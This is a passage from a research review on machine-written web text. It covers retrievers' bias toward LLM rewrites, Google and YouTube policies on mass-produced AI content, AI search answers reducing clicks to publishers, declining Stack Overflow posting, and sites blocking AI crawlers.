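One proposed cause is that retrievers give higher scores to predictable text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a passage, and machine rewrites usually have lower perplexity than the originals. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, settings that control how randomly it picks words. Rewrites made at lower temperatures had lower average perplexity and higher average relevance scores, and the correlation between the two averages was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

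Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. Ten of the 18 combinations of retriever and dataset gave a significant effect, and in all ten, lower perplexity went with higher scores. But the regression separates perplexity from meaning by using only one fact about each passage, whether a person or a model wrote it. With two sources, the estimate reduces to

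effect = (score of rewrites − score of human passages) ÷ (perplexity of rewrites − perplexity of human passages)

where each term is an average. The result is negative whenever rewrites score higher and are more predictable, even if some other difference between the sources caused the higher scores. The temperature experiment is better evidence because it compares rewrites with one another, though temperature can change more than perplexity.

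Xion and Nejdl tested the idea on individual pairs of passages. They attached a word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure perplexity from the retriever's own internal representations, and counted how often the more predictable passage in a pair also received the higher relevance score. The rate should be well above 50 percent if predictability drove the scores, but it stayed near or below 50 percent. For Contriever on SciFact, it was 42.2 percent before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 46.1 percent afterwards. However, the added layer came from a different stage of training, so it may measure perplexity poorly in a fine-tuned retriever.

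Huang and colleagues found a real but very small correlation between perplexity and relevance score. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, it was between −0.02 and −0.03 for the five label-trained retrievers, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1 percent of the variation in their scores.

### Shortcuts learned from relevance labels

Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn to prefer machine-written text from the relevance labels in their training data. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as relevant are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human passages in the same two ways. During training, a retriever can improve its results by scoring passages with these features higher whatever the query, which also raises the scores of machine rewrites. Quality filters that learn from labelled examples could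 pick up similar shortcuts.

To test this, Huang and colleagues changed the non-matching passages used in training. In one version, these were passages that people had labelled as relevant to other queries, so general features of labelled passages could no longer distinguish matching passages from non-matching ones. The average preference for rewrites was then only −0.023, compared with −0.109 when the non-matching passages were similar-looking ones from the whole collection. However, the first version also produced less accurate retrievers, and the two kinds of non-matching passage differ in difficulty as well as style. Huang and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias but do not claim that they are the only cause.

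*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) reports that newer retrievers also learn general preferences from labels. On many datasets, a simple classifier could predict from a passage's vector alone, without a query, whether people had labelled the passage as relevant, and it did so better than chance. Passages that the classifier rated highly were easier for three recent retrievers to find, even compared with otherwise similar passages. The gap was much smaller for BM25.

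Labelled passages tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or very technical passages often had no label. Valentini and colleagues did not test machine-written text, but a chatbot's general guide to descaling kettles is probably more like the labelled passages than a forum post about one old model is. The shortcut would then disadvantage the niche writing that economic models predict people will keep doing.

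The two explanations overlap, since predictability may be one of the features that models learn from labels. Labels explain more of the evidence because unsupervised retrievers do not uniformly prefer rewrites. But labels cannot explain why the retriever E5 had a value of −117.2 on SciFact before any supervised fine-tuning.

### Who writes the query

Whether term-based retrieval favours human or machine-written text depends on the wording of the query. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had Llama 3 rewrite the passages in eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. With human queries, all four term-based methods favoured human passages on every dataset. With GPT-4's queries, this preference shrank or reversed. On a dataset of informal questions, BM25's preference for human text fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on a scale from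 −1 to 1.

People and language models choose different words for the same idea. Llama 3, for example, often replaced "important" with "significant". Huang and colleagues proved for one term-based method, under simplifying assumptions, that passages get the highest expected score when they use words in the same proportions as queries do. In their data, the difference in how well human and machine-written text matched the queries had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the preference for one over the other. Human text may therefore lose its advantage in term-based search as chatbots write more of the queries.

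### Language models as judges

Search companies also use language models to judge how relevant results are. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Bing has done so alongside human assessors since late 2022. In the paper's own experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites did not receive higher grades. The reranker RankT5 also gave most rewrites nearly the same score as the original, and the few scores that changed rose as often as they fell.

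This result conflicts with the strong bias that Dai and colleagues found in monoT5, even though both rerankers build on T5 language models. The rewriting models, datasets and measures all differed, so the cause is unclear. Balog and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and it used rewriters and judges from only one model family.

The judges did strongly favour rankings produced by language models. By human assessors' labels, a perfect ordering of the results for one set of queries had an NDCG of 0.892, compared with 0.747 for an ordering by Gemini 1.5 Flash. By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the worse ordering scored higher, with 0.947 for Flash's and 0.864 for the perfect one. A company that evaluates its ranking system with such labels could miss a bias that the judge and the ranking system share.

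*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told three language models who had written their source documents. The study found that, given this information, models could instead favour documents with a stated human author when attributing their answers.

### Correcting the bias

Wang and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from each passage's score:

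corrected score = original score − effect × perplexity

Because the effect is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of less predictable passages. It was estimated from 128 examples in one dataset and applied to others. On the original dataset, the correction changed one retriever's Relative Δ over the top three places from −23.7 (favoring rewrites) to +5.9 (favoring human text). On a dataset of scientific papers, it turned the same retriever's slight preference for rewrites (−2.9) into a strong preference for human text (+29.2).

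In their study of relevance labels, Huang and colleagues instead calculate the average difference between the vectors of rewrites and human passages, and remove that component from every passage's vector. Across five datasets, this reduced the average preference for rewrites by between 33 and 90 percent, depending on the retriever. It also reduced source bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a newer model. A search company might still hesitate to use either method, because the features they suppress could include some that readers value, such as clarity.

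### From experiments to search engines and feeds

Source bias could affect a search engine when it gathers candidate pages and when it reorders them. Links, clicks and spam signals also affect the final order, and they may outweigh a small preference for certain wording. Wording probably matters most for new pages, which have few links or clicks. Machine-written pages ranked about as high as others on Bing and were less common at the top of Google's results, so any advantage from their wording did not give them a clear overall lead.

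The paired design also gives source bias more influence over ranking than it would have on the web. A passage and its rewrite are almost equally relevant, so a slight preference can decide which ranks first, while competing web pages usually differ more in content. A rewrite also keeps the facts and structure of a human original, but a content farm may generate an article from a keyword. The experiments therefore apply more directly to human-written pages reworded by a model than to pages a model writes from scratch.

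Many of the rewrites come from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. On SciFact, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's rewrites produced a weaker bias than Llama 2's in five of six retrievers. With GPT-4's rewrites, one of those five favoured the human originals. None of the experiments described here used rewrites by a model released in 2026, so the bias could differ in strength or even direction for text that publishers generate now.

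There is less evidence on recommendation feeds. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues observed source bias in recommender systems. But feeds rank items largely by predicted user behaviour, so a preference for certain wording would probably matter most for new items that few people have seen.

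## What search penalties and demonetization rules have changed

Search engines and platforms also publish rules that let them lower the rank of machine-written pages, drop them from results or stop paying for them. These rules could reduce the machine-written share of future training data if they lead publishers to produce less machine-written text. Most of the available evidence covers rank and traffic, and very little covers what publishers wrote afterwards.

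### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Google (2023) told site owners that using AI to generate content breaks its rules only if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings. It gave sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts as examples of useful automation. It also argued that banning all human writing would have been an unreasonable response to the mass-produced human writing of about ten years earlier, so it had improved its systems to reward quality instead.

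A year later, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three new spam policies:

- Scaled content abuse is producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users.
- Expired domain abuse is buying a lapsed domain and filling it with pages of little value, in order to profit from the old site's reputation.
- Site reputation abuse is placing a third party's pages on an established site, with little oversight, so that they benefit from that site's ranking.

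Google's policy on scaled content built on an older one against "automatically-generated content". Google said it could not always tell whether low-quality pages came purely from automation, so the new policy applies to content made by people, software or both. Around the same time, Google estimated that its changes would cut unhelpful content in search results by up to 40 percent, according to Pierce's *Google is starting to squash more spam and AI in search results*. This forecast covered search results, not the web as a whole.

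Google enforces the policies with automated systems and sometimes with a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies. It tells site owners who host scaled content to exclude it from Search but does not ask them to delete it.

Google also has people, called quality raters, grade sample pages under written guidelines. It uses their ratings to help evaluate its ranking systems and states that the ratings don't directly influence ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2025) quotes the January 2025 edition of the guidelines, apparently the first to mention generative AI by name. Raters must grade mass-produced pages that add nothing for visitors "Lowest", even if the raters are unsure whether a model wrote them. The use of AI alone does not determine the grade. The guidelines suggest looking for leftover phrases such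 as "As an AI language model", but only as a sign that a page may paraphrase other sources.

Some accounts make these instructions sound stricter than they are. PPC Land (2026) describes an April 2025 instruction for raters to identify AI-generated main content and potentially mark it as lowest quality. Under the January text, such a page qualifies for that rating only if it also shows little effort, little originality and little added value.

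In May 2026 Google extended the wording of its policies to cover the AI answers in its search results, which its *Latest documentation updates* presents as a clarification. According to PPC Land, marketers had noticed self-promoting "best of" lists in those answers a year earlier. A publisher who mass-produces such lists now clearly breaks Google's rules, but those rules don't apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity.

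Google has since weakened one of the three policies, the site reputation policy, in Europe. Publishers had complained about the policy, and Google changed it to address EU concerns that could have led to an antitrust fine, Reuters reported in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site. The policy on scaled content did not change.

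### Sites that lost traffic in August 2026

Google released four spam updates, which are rounds of stricter automated enforcement, between March and September 2026. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) lists the third as running from 18 to 21 August and does not name a target. Search Engine Journal (2026) reported that when the rollout ended, Google had not said whether the update was aimed at manipulation of AI answers.

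The most detailed record of the spam update's effects comes from the owner of a Japanese product-advice site. In *スパムアップデートで表示95%減*, AIUU (2026) describes publishing about 7,000 automatically generated articles in less than a year, many of them invented first-person accounts of using a product. The site appeared in Google's results an average of 4,433 times a day in the five days up to 18 August and 192 times a day in September, a drop of almost 96 percent.

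The site's average position in Google results at first slipped only from 9.6 to 10.2, while its daily appearances fell by more than half. AIUU concludes that Google removed many pages from its results at once rather than gradually lowering their rank. The owner received no notice of a manual action. Over the following three months, Bing continued to send about 33 visitors a day, roughly five times as many as Google.

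These figures allow a rough test of whether the penalty removed the incentive to publish. Just before the update, Google sent 132 visitors a day, or about seven a year per article. At a hypothetical $2 per thousand views, an article that cost one cent to draft would pay for itself in about nine months. Afterwards, Google and Bing together sent about 40 visitors a day, or two a year per article, and the same draft would take about two and a half years to pay for itself. With so few readers, each article has much less margin to lose than the successful Demand Media article in the first section.

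It is harder to establish whether the penalty changed what AIUU published. Output peaked at 1,519 articles in December 2025 and had already fallen by June, two months before the update. Anyone who simply compared the months before and after August would attribute to Google a decline that had already begun.

GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by a search consultancy, describes four other sites without naming them:

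- A site on a subject where bad advice can harm readers' health or finances lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. Software had assembled its pages from templates, with blocks of apparently AI-written text.
- A shop-link site built automatically from Amazon's product data lost its rankings for more than 14,000 queries. A detector gave the text at the bottom of its pages a very high probability of being AI-written.
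- A product-information site with over 1.5 million indexed pages dropped across all its sections. About 85 percent of the pages came from templates, but the rest included contributions from real users.
- A site with more than 250,000 pages that sent visitors on to other risky sites fell or disappeared for nearly 25,000 queries.

These cases are anecdotal. The consultancy chose them from sites that had dropped, so they cannot show how many similar sites did not drop. Each site also had faults besides any AI-written text, such as copied product data or misleading links, so it is impossible to tell how much any AI text contributed.

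The product-information site shows how a penalty can reach human writing. Google generally assumes that a page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so the users' contributions may have lost readers because of the templates around them. The effect can also last, since Google's John Mueller has said that its systems may keep rating a site by its old low-value pages (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery*).

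### Before-and-after measurements

SE Ranking, which sells rank-tracking software, avoided the problem of choosing only sites that fell by following 100,000 search terms in the United States. Between 17 and 22 August, 16.71 percent of the pages in the top ten dropped below position 100, compared with 9.2 percent over a similar period in July without a confirmed update. This suggests that the August spam update pushed an unusual number of pages out of the top 100. But the study can't show whether those pages were machine-written, because SE Ranking did not analyse individual pages or domains (Fernandez, 2026, *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*).

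*Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one* (Peña de Luna, 2026) is a running log of the best-documented comparisons, which come from a Spanish search-marketing agency's tracking of its own clients. In the August study, eight clients' sites lost 10.8 percent of their top-ten positions during the week of the update, compared with 5.6 percent the week before. One events site, whose loss rose from 9.3 to 33.7 percent, accounted for more than half of the difference. Without it, the figures were 7.4 and 5.1 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

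For the September update, Peña de Luna published the method on the second day of the rollout, before the result was known. A position counted as lost only if the site was out of the top ten when the rollout ended and still out a week later. The agency compared this period with an earlier one of the same length, using the same 608 search terms.

| | Earlier period | September update |
|---|---|---|
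| Top-ten positions at the start | 377 | 391 |
| Still lost after three weeks | 11 (2.9%) | 14 (3.6%) |
| New top-ten positions that lasted | 13 | 6 |

The difference in losses could easily be chance. The clients did gain fewer new positions, but those numbers are also small. During the rollout, the sites lost an average of 6.8 percent of their top-ten positions each day, against 1.8 percent on a normal day, and on the worst day they lost a quarter. Most of those positions came back, but someone who had measured on that day would have reported a severe penalty.

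Some of this movement may reflect tracking errors rather than real changes in ranking. On four days in early November, the agency's rank tracker placed an automotive client at positions 40, 5, 34 and 41 for a search on its main car model. Google's own data showed the client first or second on all four days, with 68 to 79 clicks a day. The tracker came from SE Ranking, which also ran the August study. Nobody has reported such faults in August, but the episode is a reason to prefer Google's data on a site's impressions and clicks to a tracker's rankings.

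None of the agency's clients is known to be a content farm, so these results mainly show that ordinary sites came through both updates without much damage. They don't show whether machine-written sites lost heavily. Peña de Luna asserts that unedited AI content "collapsed across the board" after a broader ranking change in May 2026, citing data on 8,887 domains. That data counts winners and losers, but the log has no figures on whether people or AI wrote their pages.

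### Rules on payment

A platform that pays creators can change what they earn without changing how their work ranks. YouTube's rules are the best documented, but they cover video, so they affect text corpora mainly through scripts and transcripts.

In July 2025, YouTube renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and specified that it includes mass-produced videos. YouTube called this a minor update, since such videos had never qualified for payment. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reports that a revision effective 16 July 2026 added detail on repetitive AI-generated videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics. The revision did not ban AI-generated videos. Like Google's spam policies, the policy mostly restricts low-effort and repetitive content.

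In December 2026 YouTube demonetized AI-generated music, going further than its general policy, which avoids treating AI origin itself as a reason to withhold payment. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that the company wants to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans".

Before the 2026 revision, such channels could earn a lot. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing examined the top 100 channels in each country, 15,000 in total, and found 278 that published only AI-generated videos. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that together they had over 63 billion views and might have earned about $117 million a year. That averages about $420,000 per channel, so withdrawing payment removes a much stronger incentive than it would for a small website.

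Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube had also terminated 16 channels, with a combined 4.7 billion views, by June 2026. That equals about 7 percent of the views Kapwing counted, although the terminated channels may not be among those in Kapwing's count. People who make videos without showing their faces complained that YouTube was penalising them too. If they are right, YouTube is relying partly on visible signs of mass production that also appear in some human work.

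Enforcement may also depend on outside attention. *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reports that in September 2026 YouTube acted against accounts that the news site Semafor had named earlier that week. Operators whom no journalist has noticed may be much less likely to face action.

Among platforms for writing, Medium and Reddit bar payment for AI-generated content. Independent websites depend more on advertising networks such as Google's AdSense for income. He and Govindan found AdSense code on a larger share of machine-dominated sites than of other sites, which suggests that the network has not shut most of them out, but the code alone does not prove that Google was still paying them.

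### Demotion is not deletion

A page that loses its rank or its income usually stays online, where a crawler can still collect it for a training corpus.

| Action | What the publisher loses | Can other crawlers still fetch the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Google lowers the page or drops it from results | Visitors from Google | Yes, unless the owner blocks them |
| The owner adds a noindex tag | Visitors from search engines that obey the tag | Yes, unless the owner blocks them |
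| A platform stops paying | Income | Yes, unless the platform blocks them |
| The owner or platform deletes the page | Visitors and income | No, but earlier crawls may hold a copy |

To try to recover, AIUU's owner deleted 492 articles, about 7 percent of the total, and added a noindex tag to another 5,029, or about 72 percent. The tag is a request that search engines leave a page out of their results. The owner preferred it to deletion because it is reversible and satisfies Google's policy. The owner gave a further 156 articles a tag that applied only to Google, because they still had readers on Bing. In a sample of 40 tagged articles, 35 were absent from Google's index by late November, but all of them remained online.

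The site's sitemap shrank to about 1,200 addresses, so crawlers that use sitemaps may now find those articles less easily, but they can still reach them through links from other pages.

A penalty changes a training corpus mainly by leading publishers to write fewer new pages. Suppose a site has 7,000 machine-written articles and adds 500 a month. If a penalty makes the owner stop adding articles, the existing 7,000 stay online, but the 6,000 that the owner would have added over the next year are never published.

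The effect on Common Crawl's archive could be smaller still, because Common Crawl limits how many pages it collects per domain. If it would collect 300 articles from this site in either case, stopping at 7,000 doesn't change the number collected. An owner who responds by spreading the same output over ten new domains might even get more of it into the archive, since each domain has its own limit. This may not happen, because new domains have few incoming links and low limits. Google can keep these domains out of its own results under its rule against starting new sites to evade its policies, but that rule doesn't apply to other crawlers.

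Google could use its spam judgements to filter the training data for its own models. Common Crawl and other developers lack access to those judgements and must rely on their own filters.

The overall trend gives little sign that the rules have stopped the growth of machine-written text. Google introduced its policy on scaled content in March 2024, and Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of pages online grew faster after January 2025 than before. However, models became cheaper and better over the same years, so growth might have been even faster without the policy.

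### What a sound study would need

To learn whether a penalty reduces machine writing, researchers would have to count the pages that site owners publish as well as the visitors they receive. They would also need similar sites that escaped the penalty. The simplest estimate is

effect = (change in pages published by penalised sites) − (change in pages published by comparison sites)

Suppose penalised sites go from 500 new pages a month to 200, while similar sites that weren't penalised go from 500 to 350 because the market has become crowded. The penalty then accounts for 150 pages of the 300-page drop. If the owners of the penalised sites also publish 90 pages a month on new domains, the net reduction is 60. Researchers should therefore track owners as well as sites, for example through shared AdSense accounts.

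This method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the penalty. Google does not penalise sites at random, and a site that has just published thousands of pages may be about to slow down anyway, as AIUU's did. Researchers would need many months of data from before the penalty to check whether the two groups had been changing equally.

They would also need to know who wrote the pages. A penalised publisher may switch to a newer model or run its text through a humanizer, and a detector would then find less machine writing even if the amount had not changed. Site owners' publishing logs would be more reliable, though owners who agree to share them are probably not typical.

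Under Google's change in Europe, the same page can now be under a manual action for readers outside the EEA but not for readers inside it. Researchers could compare sites whose readers are mostly in the EEA with similar sites whose readers are mostly elsewhere, counting the third-party pages each group publishes before and after 30 August 2026. The comparison would be imperfect because Google may also rank the affected sections separately within the EEA. The result also might not apply to scaled content, because the comparison would test the site reputation policy, which covers human and machine writing alike.

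### Judging quality or judging origin

Google's case for judging pages by quality is based on what readers need. Someone descaling a kettle needs correct instructions, whoever wrote them, and a bad article by a freelancer is no better than a bad one by a model. A quality rule also works when nobody can establish who wrote a page, whereas a rule based on origin needs a detector or honest disclosure. When a detector wrongly flags human writing, it harms the writer and, by the earlier condition d − f ≥ c, weakens the rule.

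But a quality rule doesn't address the composition of future training data. It allows any number of machine-written pages as long as each is useful, and it restricts less as models improve. In the two-niche example, AI wrote most of the items even when the mix of topics was perfect for readers. Judging pages one at a time also can't reveal whether a corpus has too many with similar wording and opinions. Search engines have little reason to consider the harm to whoever trains a model on those pages years later.

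Labelling AI-written pages without penalising them would let readers still find the useful ones and let developers decide whether to include them in training data. Google already requires similar labels in Merchant Center, where online shops submit product listings. Shops must mark AI-generated images in the metadata and label AI-generated titles and descriptions. For ordinary web pages, Google only suggests that owners explain how they used automation.

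AI labels are reliable only if publishers apply them honestly. Content farms that invent authors have no reason to admit to using AI, and penalizing labeled text gives other publishers a reason to hide their use too, as in Wu and colleagues' model. Publishers would therefore probably disclose AI use more honestly if the label didn't reduce their search rank or income than if it triggered demonetization, but a label without penalties would not discourage machine writing.

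Penalizing content for being AI-generated makes more sense where a platform pays known accounts and can ask them for drafts or recordings. It is a poor fit for the open web because a search engine usually has only the finished page to judge.

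## Evidence on the supply of human writing

The human share of future training data can fall even if the amount of machine-written text stays the same. People may write less because fewer readers reach them, or because they ask chatbots questions they used to post on public forums. Site owners may also block crawlers from their pages. Of these changes, researchers have measured the loss of readers most carefully, but they know much less about whether it has caused people to write less.

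### Clicks on search pages with an AI answer

In May 2024 Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, generated answers that usually appear above the ordinary search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI answer and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI answer in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

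Those percentages compare different kinds of search. An AI answer appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, and someone who asks when a film came out may not need to click on anything. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for the length and form of each query and each person's habits. For short queries that were not questions, the odds of a click were still about half as high when an AI Overview was present. They do not claim that AI Overviews caused this gap, and differences in search topic could explain part of it.

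*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an experiment. The study recruited 1,065 US users in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, users who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. The overview therefore reduced clicks by 38 percent. The two groups clicked equally often on searches without an overview. They also made the same number of searches, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

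Overviews appeared on about 42 percent of searches in the experiment. If the other searches also brought 0.61 clicks each, overviews would reduce clicks across all searches by about 16 percent. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen report that overviews reduced clicks on affected searches by 39.8 percent and that links inside the overviews drew only about 8 percent of all clicks.

A second randomised experiment, with 1,100 participants, found an effect in the same direction. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, reports that Stephanie Wang and colleagues raised the rate of clicks to outside sites by 8.8 percentage points by removing Google's AI features, and lowered it by 18.8 points by limiting people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

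Chatbots send people to other sites even less often. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found in US desktop records that people visited an outside site in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 percent of Google queries. The comparison is uneven because many ChatGPT sessions aren't attempts to find a website. Sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, which matters for publishers who earn by the page view.

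### Losses that began before AI answers

Publishers often report losses larger than 16 percent. Ziff Davis, a large US publisher, said its visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen by about 37 percent (Southern, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, 2026). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent (Abu-Fadel, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, 2026). That figure is a worst case and does not measure total visits.

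In data from Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' audiences, search referrals fell by 34 percent overall, 60 percent for small publishers and 22 percent for large ones. *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* presents these as one-year declines, while Kalau (2026), in *A 2026 study of search behavior found that 68 percent of Google*, describes the 60 percent as a two-year decline. Publishers' total traffic fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, because readers also arrive in other ways.

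None of these figures isolates the effect of AI answers. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google launched AI Overviews more than two years into that period. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that direct visits to 30 large newspaper sites were already declining before May 2024 while visits from search held steady, and that both fell afterwards. Google also made a broad change to its ranking system in August 2024, so even the later fall in search visits may have more than one cause.

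Wikipedia allows a better separation because the same article often exists in several languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. In 2024 Google showed AI Overviews by default in the United States, which supplies about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic, but not in Germany. The table gives the average monthly visits per article from search engines.

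| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English traffic kept 84.3 percent of its earlier level. If it had followed German traffic, it would have kept 89.2 percent, so it was 5.45 percent lower than expected. A comparison with French articles gives 4.82 percent. A decline about two-thirds as large as the English one occurred where AI Overviews were not the default, perhaps because of the season or because people had begun to use chatbots. If the rest of the English decline came only from US readers, their visits from search fell by about 14 percent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15 percent for English Wikipedia as a whole, but that figure predates the October 2026 revision of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study.

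### Whether fewer visits mean less writing

Lost visits make human writing unprofitable long before they do the same to machine writing. In the earlier Demand Media example, a 38 percent loss would cut an article's views from 2,000 to 1,240, slightly too few to cover the writer's $15 fee but more than enough to cover a one-cent machine draft.

There is little evidence that publishers have responded this way. Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell, but Zhao and Berman found no general cutback in writing among large newspapers. The share of job advertisements for editorial and content roles rose after ChatGPT's launch. The newspapers did not publish text faster, but the number of interactive elements on their pages grew by 68 percent relative to retail sites, perhaps because a chatbot cannot easily reproduce them. However, job advertisements do not record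 layoffs, and 30 large newspapers are a poor guide to the small publishers whose search traffic fell most.

Some communities may gain from AI answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. These answers often cite Reddit, and readers who want to join a discussion still have to visit the site.

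### Questions that people stopped posting

Contributors to question-and-answer sites mostly write for free, so advertising income matters less there than whether people still ask questions. Stack Overflow, the largest such site for programmers, is the best-studied case. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared its activity before and after ChatGPT's launch with activity on sites they expected ChatGPT to affect less. These were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because the first version of ChatGPT was worse at mathematics than at programming.

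After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites and mathematics forums, according to a 2023 preprint. In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, the estimated fall was 25 percent within six months. ChatGPT was less accessible in Russia and China and less capable at mathematics, but some people in those countries and some mathematicians still used it, which would make both estimates too low.

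*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell 26 percent after ChatGPT's release, from 212,775 to 157,187. This before-and-after comparison includes any decline that was already under way.

Posting fell more for programming languages on which models had more training data. This resembles the two-niche example, in which people stopped writing where AI served readers well. The drop in posts may therefore overstate the loss for common questions, because old posts already answer them. But as models learn the less common languages, people may stop asking about those in public too.

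A question put to a chatbot also leaves no public page, and the conversation stays with the company that runs the chatbot, where other developers cannot collect it. The posts that remain on Stack Overflow may not all be written by people. The site banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT launched. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) examines the spread of words typical of language models across the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow.

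People may also contribute less because they object to AI training on their work. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which photographers whose pictures had gone into an AI training set left the photo platform at a higher rate than others and uploaded less. Writers may behave differently, since it is easier for a photographer to recognise a generated picture as a rival product than for a writer to recognise generated text as one.

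### Sites that turn crawlers away

Writing can also stay online but drop out of future training corpora when sites restrict crawling. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited robots.txt files and terms of service on 14,000 domains that supply common training corpora. In C4, a corpus made from a 2019 Common Crawl release, full robots.txt restrictions covered about 5 percent of all tokens by 2024, and 28 percent of tokens from the most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the corpus.

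Crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Crawlers do not normally read terms of service, which are written in legal prose, so a page whose terms forbid AI training can still enter an archive.

Restrictions are much rarer on ordinary websites. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Most of these sites came from Common Crawl's lists, which leave out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, which includes such sites, 4.3 percent opted out. Common Crawl's list missed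 about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

Many of the owners never made a choice, since platform and hosting defaults produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones. When a provider set the opt-out by default, it stayed on for 60 to 95 percent of the provider's sites, but at most 2.1 percent of owners turned it on when they had to do it themselves. A single e-commerce company can therefore opt thousands of shops out of AI training, regardless of who wrote their product descriptions.

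News sites block AI crawlers much more often, usually on purpose. About 75 percent of the 30 newspapers Zhao and Berman studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10 percent of top retailers. Blocking may reduce traffic. Visits fell by about 7 percent in the six weeks after a newspaper introduced a block. However, the estimate was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

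Paywalls keep text from crawlers more reliably than robots.txt does. If a newspaper sends the full article only to subscribers, a crawler receives the headline and perhaps a paragraph. Some sites also configure their servers to refuse AI crawlers. Neither measure has to appear in robots.txt, so audits of those files understate how much writing crawlers can't access.

However, human text that has already been copied stays available after a site blocks a crawler. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that many sites with pages in an image-and-text training set built from Common Crawl's archive had robots.txt files naming Common Crawl's crawler. The owners had probably added the rule after Common Crawl archived their pages. A block therefore mainly affects future writing.

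### How blocking changes the remainder

If human-written sites block crawlers more often than content farms do, the machine-written share of an open crawl rises even if no one generates more text. Suppose people wrote 800 of 1,000 pages and models wrote the other 200. The table shows what a crawler finds after some of those pages are blocked.

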